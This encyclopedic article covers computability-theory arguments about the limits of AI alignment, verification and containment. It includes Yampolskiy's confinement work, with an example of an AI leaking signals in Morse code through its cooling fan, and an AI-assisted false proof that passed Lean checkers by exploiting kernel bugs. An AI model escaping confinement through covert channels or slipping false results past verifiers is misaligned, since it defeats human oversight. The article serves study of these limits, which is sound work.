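# Impossibility arguments for AI alignment and containment from computability theory

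## What Turing, Gödel and Rice proved about programs and proofs

Impossibility arguments for AI alignment and containment are attempts to prove mathematically that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently advanced AI system. Alignment means that a system's behaviour meets the goals or rules its designers intend. Containment means preventing a system from acting on the world in ways that harm people. The arguments draw on theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and H. G. Rice published between 1931 and 1953. For example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) concluded that limits inherent in computing make it impossible in principle to contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field.

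People care about impossibility claims because a theorem, unlike an engineering problem, cannot be overcome with more money or effort. If one of these proofs applies to real systems, the safe course may be not to build them, and some proponents conclude this.

The participants in this debate all accept the theorems of Turing, Gödel and Rice but disagree about what they imply for AI. Understanding the disagreement requires a few ideas from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems an algorithm can solve.

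### Programs and decidable questions

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow. Theorists usually work with Turing machines, idealised devices that read one symbol at a time from an unlimited tape. A finite table of rules determines what the machine writes, how it moves along the tape and how its internal state changes. Ordinary programming languages can compute the same functions as Turing machines if memory is unlimited, and the Church–Turing thesis is the assumption that no mechanical procedure can compute more. A machine or language is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given unlimited memory and time. Because a program is a text, one program can take another as its input, as a compiler or a virus scanner does.

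A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with a set of possible inputs, such as "is this number prime?" or "does this program ever print a zero?" It is decidable if a single algorithm always stops with the correct answer for every input in the set, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. An undecidable problem may still have an algorithm that answers correctly for most inputs and prints "don't know" for the rest.

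### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. The answer is obvious for many programs, but it can be hard to find even for a tiny one. For example, a program of a few lines can go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. This program stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A general method for solving the halting problem would settle that conjecture, and many others, by analyzing a short program.

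No general method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the proof that textbooks now use. This diagonal argument supposes that such a method exists, then builds a program that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of the prediction.

1. Suppose that a program H decides the halting problem. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always stops, and it outputs "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs forever on x.
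2. Write a new program Q that uses H as a subroutine. Q takes the text of a program p as its input and runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
3. If H outputs "yes", Q enters an endless loop. If H outputs "no", Q stops at once.
4. Q is itself a program with a text, so run Q on the text of Q.
5. If Q stops, then H must have output "no", which was the wrong answer. If Q runs forever, then H must have output "yes", which was also wrong.
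6. H therefore fails on Q, contrary to the supposition. No program decides the halting problem.

The argument is also constructive. Given any candidate for H, it shows how to build a particular program on which that candidate either gives a wrong answer or never answers. The program depends on the candidate because it contains the candidate as a part.

Turing (1936), *On Computable Numbers*, does not strictly contain the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, although papers on AI usually credit it with the theorem. Turing described machines that run forever, printing the digits of a number, and did not use the word "halt". He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, and then whether it ever prints a given symbol. The second question is nearly the same as the halting problem, because one can always make a program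 print a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem. Hamkins and Nenu think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result, and none of the arguments about AI depends on the attribution.

It is harder to confirm that a program will run forever than to confirm that it stops. Running a program until it stops confirms that it does, but waiting never confirms that it will run forever, since a program that has run for a billion steps may stop at the next one. A monitor can still detect some programs that will run forever, because a program that returns to exactly the same configuration as before is in a repeating loop. Hamkins and Nenu note that the cases out of reach are those in which a program runs forever without repeating itself, as the Goldbach search does if the conjecture is true.

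No monitor can recognise every program that never stops. An algorithm can list every program that does stop. If another could list every program that does not, we could decide the halting problem by running both and waiting for a given program to appear on one of the lists. Since the halting problem is undecidable, the second algorithm cannot exist. The halting problem is still semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but perhaps not every "no". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* treats the existence of questions that are semi-decidable but undecidable as the abstract core of Gödel's first theorem. The distinction matters for safety because waiting can confirm that a program will at some point delete a file, but the claim "this program will never delete the file" has the same form as "this program never stops".

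These results apply to machines with unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with a fixed memory must eventually stop or repeat a configuration, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. This helps little in practice, because a device with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits.

### Reduction and Rice's theorem

Once the halting problem is known to be undecidable, other problems can be proved undecidable by reduction, which means showing that a solution to them would also solve the halting problem. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a zero. Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x with p's printing switched off and then prints a zero. The new program prints a zero exactly if p stops on x, so an algorithm that could always predict the printing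 of zeros would decide the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues built their containment proof the same way, replacing the step that prints a zero with a routine that harms humans.

Rice showed that the pattern works for a very wide range of questions at once. His theorem relies on the distinction between what a program computes and how it is written. Two programs may sort a list by different methods, one long and slow and the other short and fast, and still give the same output for every input. A property of programs is semantic if any two programs with the same input-output behaviour either both have it or both lack it. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives this as a formal definition. "Outputs 0 on input 7" and "stops on every input" are semantic. "Is shorter than a thousand characters" and "contains no instruction that opens a network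 connection" are not, because they concern the program's text, and a simple scan can decide them. "Stops within a thousand steps on input 7" is not semantic either, because a faster program can compute the same thing, and running the program for a thousand steps decides it.

Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The textbook proof is a reduction.

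1. Let S be such a property, and let L be a program that loops forever on every input. Suppose that L lacks S. (If L has S, argue about "not S" instead. An algorithm that decides one decides the other, with the answers swapped.)
2. Choose a program g that has S. There is one, because some programs have S.
3. Given any program p and input x, write a program N that works as follows. On input y, N first runs p on x and throws the result away. If that run ends, N runs g on y and gives g's output.
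4. If p stops on x, N computes exactly what g computes, so N has S. If p never stops on x, N never gets past its first stage on any input. It then computes what L computes, which is nothing, so N lacks S.
5. An algorithm that decides S would therefore, when given the text of N, reveal whether p stops on x. No algorithm can do that for every p and x, so no algorithm decides S.

Writing N takes no insight into p, only the pasting together of texts.

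Brossard's preprint partly answers the objection that Rice's theorem is an artefact of self-reference with no bearing on normal software. It derives the theorem from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. For each equation, Brossard constructs two programs that search for a solution. If they find one, the first goes on to behave like a program that lacks the property in question and the second like a program that has it. If there is no solution, both search forever and behave identically. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore give different answers for the two programs exactly when the equation is solvable, so it would also decide solvability, which no algorithm can do. Neither program refers to itself, and Brossard checked the proof with Rocq, software that verifies each step of a formal proof. The result still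 depends on self-reference indirectly, because the known proofs that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable start from the undecidability of halting.

Rice's theorem was originally stated for sets of numbers that a program can list. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) explained it as meaning that no general method can extract any information about such a set from the program that lists it, but added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

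He also found that questions about the whole set of a program's outputs remain undecidable even when programs that may run forever are excluded. This holds even for the narrower class of primitive recursive functions (roughly, those computable with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin). For example, given a program p and an input x, one can write a program that, on input n, runs p on x for n steps and outputs 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This program always stops, but deciding whether it outputs 1 for some n means deciding whether p halts on x, which is the halting problem. The restriction does make the output for any single input decidable, since one can run the program on that input.

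### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Gödel's theorems of 1931 are about proofs. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. It is consistent if no statement is provable in it together with its own negation, and complete if, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation is provable. The first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that a theory leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable if it meets these conditions:

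- It is consistent. In an inconsistent theory every statement is provable, so the theory is trivially complete.
- It is mechanically checkable. An algorithm can recognise the axioms and can tell whether a given text is a valid proof.
- It contains enough arithmetic. Seven simple axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are sufficient.

The theorem's arithmetic condition excludes several substantial theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among them the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both. These theories are complete, and an algorithm can decide which of their statements are provable.

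By the second incompleteness theorem, such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. This theorem requires the theory to contain slightly more arithmetic than the first does. As Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems*, part of the first theorem's proof can be carried out inside the theory, which gives a formal proof that if the theory is consistent, then Gödel's unprovable sentence holds. If the theory could also prove its consistency, it could prove that sentence, which the first theorem rules out.

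Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem before Turing's work and without machines, but it follows quickly from the undecidability of the halting problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the derivation in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. Suppose that a mechanically checkable theory could express claims about programs and were both complete and sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. To find out whether a program stops, we could search all possible proofs in order until we found one that it stops or one that it runs forever. Completeness guarantees that the search ends, and soundness guarantees that the answer is right. This procedure would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such theory exists.

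If a program stops, a theory with enough arithmetic can prove that it stops by reproducing its finite run step by step. The missing proofs must therefore include proofs that certain programs never stop. For every sound theory of this kind, some program runs forever but the theory cannot prove that it does.

Soundness is a stronger assumption than consistency. A theory can falsely prove that some program stops without ever contradicting itself, because no finite run of the program refutes the claim. To assume only consistency, Aaronson replaces halting with a task he calls consistent guessing. The solver is given a program that may accept, reject or run forever. It must output "accept" if the program accepts and "reject" if the program rejects. If the program runs forever, the solver may output either answer, but it must output one. A diagonal construction shows that no program can do this.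 If one could, a second program could use it to guess what any program does on its own text, and then output the opposite. The second program always stops, so the guess about its run on its own text must be correct, but it outputs the opposite of that guess, which is a contradiction. Yet a complete and consistent theory would make the task easy. A solver could search for a proof or a refutation of "this program accepts". The search must end because the theory is complete, and if the program stops, consistency rules out a proof of the wrong outcome. Aaronson notes that Kleene's 1967 textbook has essentially the same argument.

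Provability is always relative to a theory, and a statement that is unprovable in one theory is provable in another, if only because one can add it as an axiom. Many popular accounts present Gödel's result as the discovery of truths that nobody can prove, which the encyclopedia entry calls a common misunderstanding. Likewise, the second theorem does not prevent mathematicians from establishing a theory's consistency by a convincing argument from outside it.

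### The order of the quantifiers

Let a verifier be any program that judges whether other programs are safe. If safety is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, two claims about verifiers sound alike:

- For every verifier there is some program on which it fails.
- There is some program on which every verifier fails.

Rice's theorem establishes the first claim. The second does not follow from it, just as there is no largest whole number even though every whole number has a larger one.

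The second claim is false. Any given program is either safe or unsafe. A verifier that approves every program is right about it if it is safe, and a verifier that rejects every program is right if it is unsafe. These verifiers are useless in practice, but they show that undecidability is a property of questions about infinitely many programs, not of any single program. Adding a program and its correct answer to a list of exceptions also repairs a verifier that failed on that program. If a verifier failed on only finitely many programs, a finite list of exceptions would make it perfect, which Rice's theorem rules out. Every verifier therefore fails on infinitely many programs, and the repairs never end, but for each of those programs some other verifier gives the right answer. Gödel's theorem has the same structure, with theories in place of verifiers and statements in place of programs.

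None of this shows which of the two answers is correct for a particular program. Finding out may be easy, very hard, or beyond every known method, depending on the program. Alfonseca and colleagues explain in their glossary that the halting theorem allows for predicting whether some programs halt, but not all. Critics of their containment proof base their main objection on this distinction.

### Universal and conservative verifiers

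Two kinds of verifier recur throughout the debate. A universal verifier always stops and correctly reports whether a program is safe, for every possible program. A conservative verifier also always stops and never approves an unsafe program, but it may reject safe ones.

| | Universal verifier | Conservative verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on every program | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict on an unsafe program | Rejects | Rejects |
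| Verdict on a safe program | Approves | Approves or rejects |
| What a rejection means | The program is unsafe | The program is unsafe, or the verifier could not establish that it is safe |
| Can one exist for all programs? | No, if safety is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack | Yes |

The simplest conservative verifier rejects every program, while useful ones approve programs of a restricted kind and reject the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues cite formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, as a working example in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling, but they doubt that anything similar would work for a superintelligence.

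Rice's theorem puts one constraint on conservative verifiers. The set of programs that such a verifier approves is decidable, because running the verifier shows whether a program is in it. If that set depended only on what programs compute, Rice's theorem implies that it would contain every program or none. A conservative verifier that approves some programs and rejects others must therefore approve one program and reject another that computes the same thing. Because the verdict depends on how a program is written, a programmer may have to rewrite a safe program in a form that the verifier can approve.

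## From virus detection to machine ethics, 1984 to 2014

Computer security had an undecidability result decades before the papers on AI. In 1984 Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, asked whether software could reliably find computer viruses. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. Cohen (1984), *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave a short proof that no program can separate viruses from all other programs without error. The journal version, Cohen (1987), *Computer Viruses*, repeats the proof and reports experiments. In five trials on a Unix system, his test virus gained full control in under an hour each time.

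### Cohen's proof

The proof is a diagonal construction like the one for the halting problem, with infection in place of stopping.

1. Suppose that a detector D takes the text of any program, always stops, and outputs "virus" if the program infects others and "clean" if it does not.
2. Write a program C that contains D and runs D on C's own text.
3. If D outputs "virus", C infects nothing. If D outputs "clean", C infects another program.
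4. D is therefore wrong about C in both cases, so no such detector exists.

The proof assumes that D gives a definite answer about every program and never errs in either direction. It also assumes that C can contain and run D. Keeping D secret might prevent an attacker from writing C, but D would still be wrong about C, because the theorem covers all possible programs, including those nobody has written.

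A reduction avoids the issue because it doesn't need a program that runs the detector on itself. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans takes any program P and builds a new program that runs P, redirecting its file changes to temporary copies, and then infects a file. The new program is a virus if and only if P halts, so a perfect virus detector would decide the halting problem.

The contradiction disappears if D is only a conservative verifier, which may raise false alarms. D must output "virus" for C, because C would infect something if D passed it. C then does nothing, so the only result is a false alarm.

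Cohen himself limited his result, writing that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme" and that for any particular scheme, some virus can get around it. Rice's theorem has the same order of quantifiers. Cohen's statement is compatible with another classic result that seems to contradict it, the existence of undetectable viruses, which 3OHA lists in the blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024). An undetectable virus in this sense rewrites itself as it spreads, so it is an infinite family of programs. For each candidate detector, the family includes a member that contains that detector and defeats it. Some other detector still gives the correct verdict on that member.

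### An industry that accepts errors

Since perfect detection was impossible, Cohen proposed that defenders accept many false alarms, and even some misses, to catch a large number of viruses. For example, they could flag events that are rare in normal use, although an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it. He had trouble interesting funders in countermeasures. *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003) reports that the US National Science Foundation turned down his application three years after the 1984 paper because the subject was not "of current interest".

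Detection still became an industry, and it works roughly as Cohen suggested. Evans describes vendors as balancing false alarms, which annoy customers, against missed viruses. Customers buy these products even though they are provably imperfect. An undecidability result therefore does not show that partial solutions are useless, or even bad. It gives no error rate, so a detector could fail on one program in a billion or on half of them.

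The record of virus scanners is less reassuring where a single miss would be catastrophic. A scanner that misses one virus in a thousand is a good product, because users can usually restore their files and the vendor can update the scanner. But if it scans a thousand dangerous programs, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 63 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes this kind of argument about advanced AI. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that controlling such systems would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced AI becomes, and he does not think complex software can achieve that. His argument relies on the fact that software can fail under attack and misuse, so it would have force even if virus detection were decidable.

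A conservative verifier would never approve a harmful program, but it is hard to build one that still approves enough programs to be useful. Commercial scanners provide little evidence on this, because they both miss viruses and flag harmless programs. Cohen met this problem with policies that restrict where information may flow in a computer system. Tracking the flow exactly takes an impractical amount of computation, so a cautious system has to overestimate the danger and block some legitimate sharing. He expected such systems to become less and less usable, tending towards complete isolation. In 1987 he considered isolation the only provably safe policy, but he thought it usually unacceptable because people want to share programs and data.

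Another possible way around undecidability is to watch programs as they run, although Cohen argued that perfect detection by behaviour is undecidable too. Under his definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus, but only particular inputs trigger the infection. A detector would have to recognise those inputs by their text, which returns to the original problem of detection from text. Evans is more optimistic about monitors that disrupt malicious actions, and sees no theoretical reason why they could not be perfect. He thinks the hard part is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop all of it without also stopping useful programs. Both can be right, because Cohen's detector has to predict an infection, while a monitor only has to block a specified action when a program attempts it.

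### A robot that cannot always do the right thing

Thirty years after Cohen's proof, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler at the Technical University of Darmstadt applied the same mathematics to ethics in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014). Some engineers and scholars had suggested that autonomous weapons programmed with the laws of war might behave better than human soldiers. The three researchers set out to refute the strongest version of this claim by finding a situation in which one of two choices is clearly right but no machine can always recognise it.

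They reached it through four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will hurt people unless someone intervenes. In the first version, diverting the trolley saves a group of children but injures some workers, so no choice is simply right. In the second, a villain stands at the switch, ready to send the trolley towards the workers. Shooting her seems justified, but she is about to change her mind, so the shot would do needless harm. In the third, she pulls the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move, so shooting her is again needless. The agent fails in the second version because the future is open, and in the third because it lacks information.

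The fourth version removes both excuses. The villainess, who claims to have reformed, is now the engineer who wrote the software for a new automatic switch, and she hands over its complete source code. A robot must keep her in custody if any input would make the software direct a train onto a track closed for repair work. Otherwise it must release her and let her install the software. She also promises that, for some fixed number c, the software always stops within c·n + c steps on an input of length n. This promise rules out endless loops, so it might seem to rule out the halting problem.

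The promised time limit does not make the problem decidable, just as excluding programs that run forever did not make Rice's questions about a program's outputs decidable. The reduction is similar. For any program B and input y, one can write switch software A that takes an input of length n and simulates the first n steps of B running on y. If B stops within those steps, A executes a marked instruction, which in the story sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise A stops without executing it. If the simulation is efficient, A stays within the time limit, and some input makes it execute the marked instruction if and only if B stops on y. A robot that always judged such software correctly would therefore decide the halting problem.

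The problem is undecidable because the inputs can be any length. If the switch could only receive inputs of up to 100 bits, the robot could in principle try all of them, and each trial would end within a known time. But there are about 2.5 × 10^30 such inputs, too many to test in practice. A real inspector would have to reason about the code instead, which may be easy or hard depending on how the engineer wrote it.

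Englert and colleagues concluded that every AI running on a computer must, in some cases, fail to identify which of two choices is morally right. They conceded that these cases might be rare and contrived, but explained that it is hard to define how rare they are, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion on which a method succeeds depends on how one encodes programs as text.

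The theorem is about inspecting code, and it applies to ethics because the paper defines moral behaviour as detaining the engineer if and only if her software is malicious. A robot that kept her in custody until she proved her software safe would never let malicious software through, but it might hold an innocent engineer indefinitely, which is wrong under the paper's definition. Many people would instead judge the robot by whether it acted reasonably on what it could establish, and undecidability does not prevent it from meeting that standard.

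Englert and colleagues also adapted the story to drones that land on convoys of self-driving cars and inspect their software. The drones must use deadly force if, and only if, the software is malicious. Englert and colleagues supported a ban on autonomous weapons and wrote that it would be best never to develop them. The theorem supports only part of their case. It refutes the claim that a machine could always choose rightly, but they expressly made no claim about whether a human inspector would do better, so the theorem gives no reason to trust soldiers over machines. The rest of their case concerns responsibility. If a machine acts without an identifiable operator, there is nobody to punish, and a government might misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as a "provably unavoidable exception".

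Their advice for AI systems in general was more moderate and included registration, a legally responsible custodian and tamper-resistant logs. They also wanted producers to supply a specification, the software, and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The proof requirement avoids the undecidability result because an inspector only has to check a finished proof, which is decidable, rather than judge arbitrary software. The inspector can reject any product without a proof, so producers must write software whose safety they can prove.

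In the thought experiment, the robot judges a piece of railway software. Englert and colleagues noted in passing that their result also applies when the program being judged is the robot's own, which supports the suspicion that the moral behaviour of AI systems may be hard to predict or verify. Most later papers on AI safety use this second version.

They also make no claim about human abilities, unlike an older argument that used Gödel to place minds above machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed that the first incompleteness theorem proves that minds cannot be explained as machines, because a human can see the truth of a sentence that a given consistent machine cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose developed a variant, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes in summary. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.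 I know that my reasoning is sound, so F together with the assumption that I am F is also sound, and I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. The enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, so F does not capture all my reasoning. Most scholars reject the argument. A common objection is that Gödel's theorem yields only a conditional, "if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", which the system can also prove, and nobody has shown that a human mind is consistent. Koellner points out that Gödel himself did not claim that his theorems show that the mind cannot be mechanised. Arguments that now use Gödel against AI safety do not require humans to surpass machines. Haider, for example, takes incompleteness to suggest that logical contradictions limit any attempt to control AI through hard-coded commands. Such an argument can allow that human reasoning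 is mechanical, in which case human overseers face the same limits as their tools. It avoids the main weakness of Lucas's argument, but it still has to show that controlling an AI requires proving one of the statements that Gödel's theorem shows to be unprovable within a given system.

### Confinement as a security problem

Two years before the Darmstadt paper, Yampolskiy had approached AI as a computer security problem, without using an impossibility theorem. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) addressed the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of how to seal off a superintelligent system so that it cannot affect the outside world. He defined this as the AI confinement problem, reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the system.

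Treating containment as a security problem means looking for leaks through what security researchers call covert channels, routes that the designers never intended to carry information. Yampolskiy's later essay *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends signals in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. The essay describes long-term secure confinement as unlikely and presents the protocol as a way to give researchers a little more time. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, published in The Conversation, Yampolskiy also wrote that people could contain a potentially dangerous AI much as they control self-replicating computer viruses.

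Undecidability doesn't prevent people from sealing a system off, because a sealed box holds safe and unsafe programs alike and nobody has to tell them apart. Confinement is difficult because people want to use what is inside. A confined AI can influence people through every answer they read, just as an infection could spread through every shared program in Cohen's systems. To release only the harmless answers, someone has to judge which ones are harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues later based their proof on the need for this judgment and concluded that containment is impossible, whereas Yampolskiy had called it unlikely to last.

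## The infinite regress of verifiers, from 2016

If a confined AI's answers are released only when they are harmless, something must judge which ones are, and people have to trust that judge. Four years after his paper on confinement, Yampolskiy (2016) argued in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that nobody can fully verify a mathematical proof, a program or an AI system, because whatever does the verifying needs verification too. Physica Scripta published the paper in 2017 as *What are the ultimate limits to computational techniques*.

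### Yampolskiy's theory of verifiers

In mathematics, a verifier in Yampolskiy's sense is an agent that checks a given proof step by step, from the axioms to the conclusion. He extends the idea to software, scientific theories and the behaviour of AI systems. His verifiers need not be programs, and he sorts them by what they are:

- Individual people have always been the default. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors.
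- Communities of mathematicians accept a theorem after enough members have examined and used it.
- Programs can check proofs too long for anyone to read, but they are worse than people at seeing the big picture.
- Hybrids are usually mathematicians who work with a proof-checking program.
- Oracles are hypothetical devices that answer questions no algorithm can decide, such as the halting problem.
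- Superintelligences, also hypothetical, could check every decidable proof, including those that other superintelligences write.

Yampolskiy argues that a proof deserves no more trust than the verifier that approved it. That verifier may be faulty, so another must check it, but that one may be faulty too, and so on without end. In practice the chain stops, typically at a single human whose brain nobody knows how to verify. He concludes that further checks raise the probability that a proof is correct but never bring it to 100 percent. He adds that a verifier that checks itself does not end the regress, because an error could cause it to report wrongly that it is correct.

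Yampolskiy calls this limit unverifiability and considers it more general than Gödel's incompleteness, but the paper contains no theorem about it. Undecidability has an exact definition, which makes proofs about it possible, whereas he describes unverifiability only as "a fundamental limitation on verification" of proofs, software, intelligent agents and all formal systems. His premises are well-supported empirical observations that people make mistakes, hardware fails, and software contains between 2 and 50 bugs per thousand lines, according to the estimates he cites.

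Yampolskiy does list Rice's and Gödel's theorems among the further obstacles to verification, and he quotes David Jilk's conclusion that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent absolutely conforms to a given set of rules. Those results would hold even if every verifier worked perfectly. Yampolskiy grants that unverifiability applies to his own argument too, which is therefore "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

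### Fallible verifiers and universal verifiers

The claim that no verifier is certain is independent of the claim that no verifier can judge every program. Multiplication is decidable, but a calculator can still give a wrong product if its circuits fail. A machine that never malfunctioned still could not decide the halting problem.

The remedies differ too. Repeating a calculation on a second machine guards against malfunction, but adding machines does not make an undecidable question decidable. A conservative verifier avoids undecidability, but a bug in its code could still make it approve something dangerous.

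Yampolskiy conflates the claims when he turns to AI. He argues that AI is unverifiable because an AI can serve as a verifier, and verifiers are unverifiable. At most, this shows that nobody can be completely certain about an AI system. The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator, which can verify arithmetic, so it gives no reason to think that AI is harder to verify than other software. He argues for that separately, by proposing that capability and control trade off against each other much as position and momentum do in quantum mechanics, but he offers this as an analogy and does not derive it.

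### Whether the regress is vicious

Philosophers call a regress vicious if one would have to complete it to get what one wants. The regress of verifiers is vicious for someone who wants certainty, since no finite chain of checks provides it, but someone who wants a very low chance of error can stop after a few good checks. Yampolskiy accepts this and expects probabilistic methods to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

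That is too optimistic unless the checks fail independently. If each verifier misses a given error one time in a hundred, three verifiers that fail independently all miss it one time in a million. But suppose one error in a thousand is of a kind that none of them can detect, perhaps because they share a design. The chance of a miss then never falls below one in a thousand, however many verifiers of that design one adds. Whether the regress does harm in practice therefore depends on how simple the verifiers are and how much they have in common.

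### Small trusted kernels

Developers of proof assistants have worked on this problem for decades. A proof assistant is software that lets people write formal proofs and checks them against the rules of logic. Modern ones are large and include many routines that search for proofs, and no one could be confident that all of this code is correct. Developers therefore design them so that a false theorem can get through only if a small part, the kernel, is faulty.

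The kernel belongs to the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the result to be reliable. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, traces the term to a 1981 paper on computer security. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that "trusted" can be misleading, because it means that correctness depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves trust.

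Lecture slides from the ITP School (2023) describe two ways to keep the kernel small. In the de Bruijn approach, the proof assistant writes a complete proof, and a simple, separate program checks it. In the LCF approach, named after an early theorem prover, theorems are a type of data that only the kernel can create, by applying the rules of inference. A faulty search routine therefore cannot create a false theorem, though it may fail to find a proof.

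HOL Light, a proof assistant of the LCF kind, has a kernel of only about 400 lines of code, which cover ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms (Hales, *Developments in Formal Proofs*, 2014). *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), which establishes the densest way to pack equal spheres, uses HOL Light for most of the proof. Every HOL Light proof, however long, depends on the same kernel, so the regress does not start again with each new theorem.

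Hales describes three checks on that program. Many computer scientists, logicians and mathematicians, himself included, have read it. Researchers have also proved it correct in HOL Light, after adding an axiom to strengthen the logic. They needed the axiom because, by Gödel's second theorem, the original system could not be expected to prove its own consistency. Other researchers then translated this proof into two related assistants, HOL Zero and HOL4, and verified it again. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the kernel is one particular program. Yampolskiy quotes two computer scientists saying that "one cannot prove the correctness of the formal prover itself". This is right if it means a proof that relies on nothing else, but too strong otherwise.

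A correct kernel is still not enough. HOL Light runs in the programming language OCaml, which used to let a program edit the text of a theorem after the kernel had approved it. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar set out to close gaps like this. They built a clone of HOL Light and proved that every theorem it exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. Their proof covers the machine code that runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They wrote the proof in HOL4, so it depends on HOL4 being correct.

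Hardware can still cause errors. Hales notes that stray particles cause a steady stream of memory errors, at a rate that depends partly on altitude, and that correctness proofs describe idealised machines, not physical ones. He still considers formalised mathematics orders of magnitude more reliable than conventionally refereed papers. This is an expert's judgement, not a measured error rate, but the checks he lists make it plausible.

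### A false proof that passed two checkers

Kernels sometimes fail. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports several critical bugs involving the kernel of Coq, another widely used proof assistant. In July 2026, a bug in the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, showed how checks can fail together.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually gives 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker in a different programming language. The developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explained that the official kernel failed to check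 one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression that the disproof had put there.

The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report, and nanoda's maintainers had already fixed the one in their checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the kernel bug would have allowed a proof of any statement. A third checker, Lean4Lean, shared the bug because its developers had copied the relevant part from the official kernel. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that the effort to verify this checker had earlier exposed a different soundness bug.

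Independent checking arguably held up well, since defeating it took two separate bugs and both were quick to repair. But the disproof exploited both bugs by construction, not by chance, and the calculation that assumes independent failures does not apply when someone searches for an input that every checker gets wrong. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. One of Lean's developers suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

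This matters if people want to use proof checkers on the output of an AI they do not trust. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and lists "unaligned AI" among the reasons to use its strictest procedure. In that procedure, the user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and a tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and passes it to several checkers. The user still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the tool and the isolation work, that no bug affects all the checkers at once, and that the statement means what the user thinks it means.

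### Finding a proof and checking one

A checker can be far simpler than the system whose proofs it checks. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. A program checks a proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and it always finishes because the proof is finite. Finding a proof means searching through infinitely many candidates, and in a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide whether a given statement has a proof.

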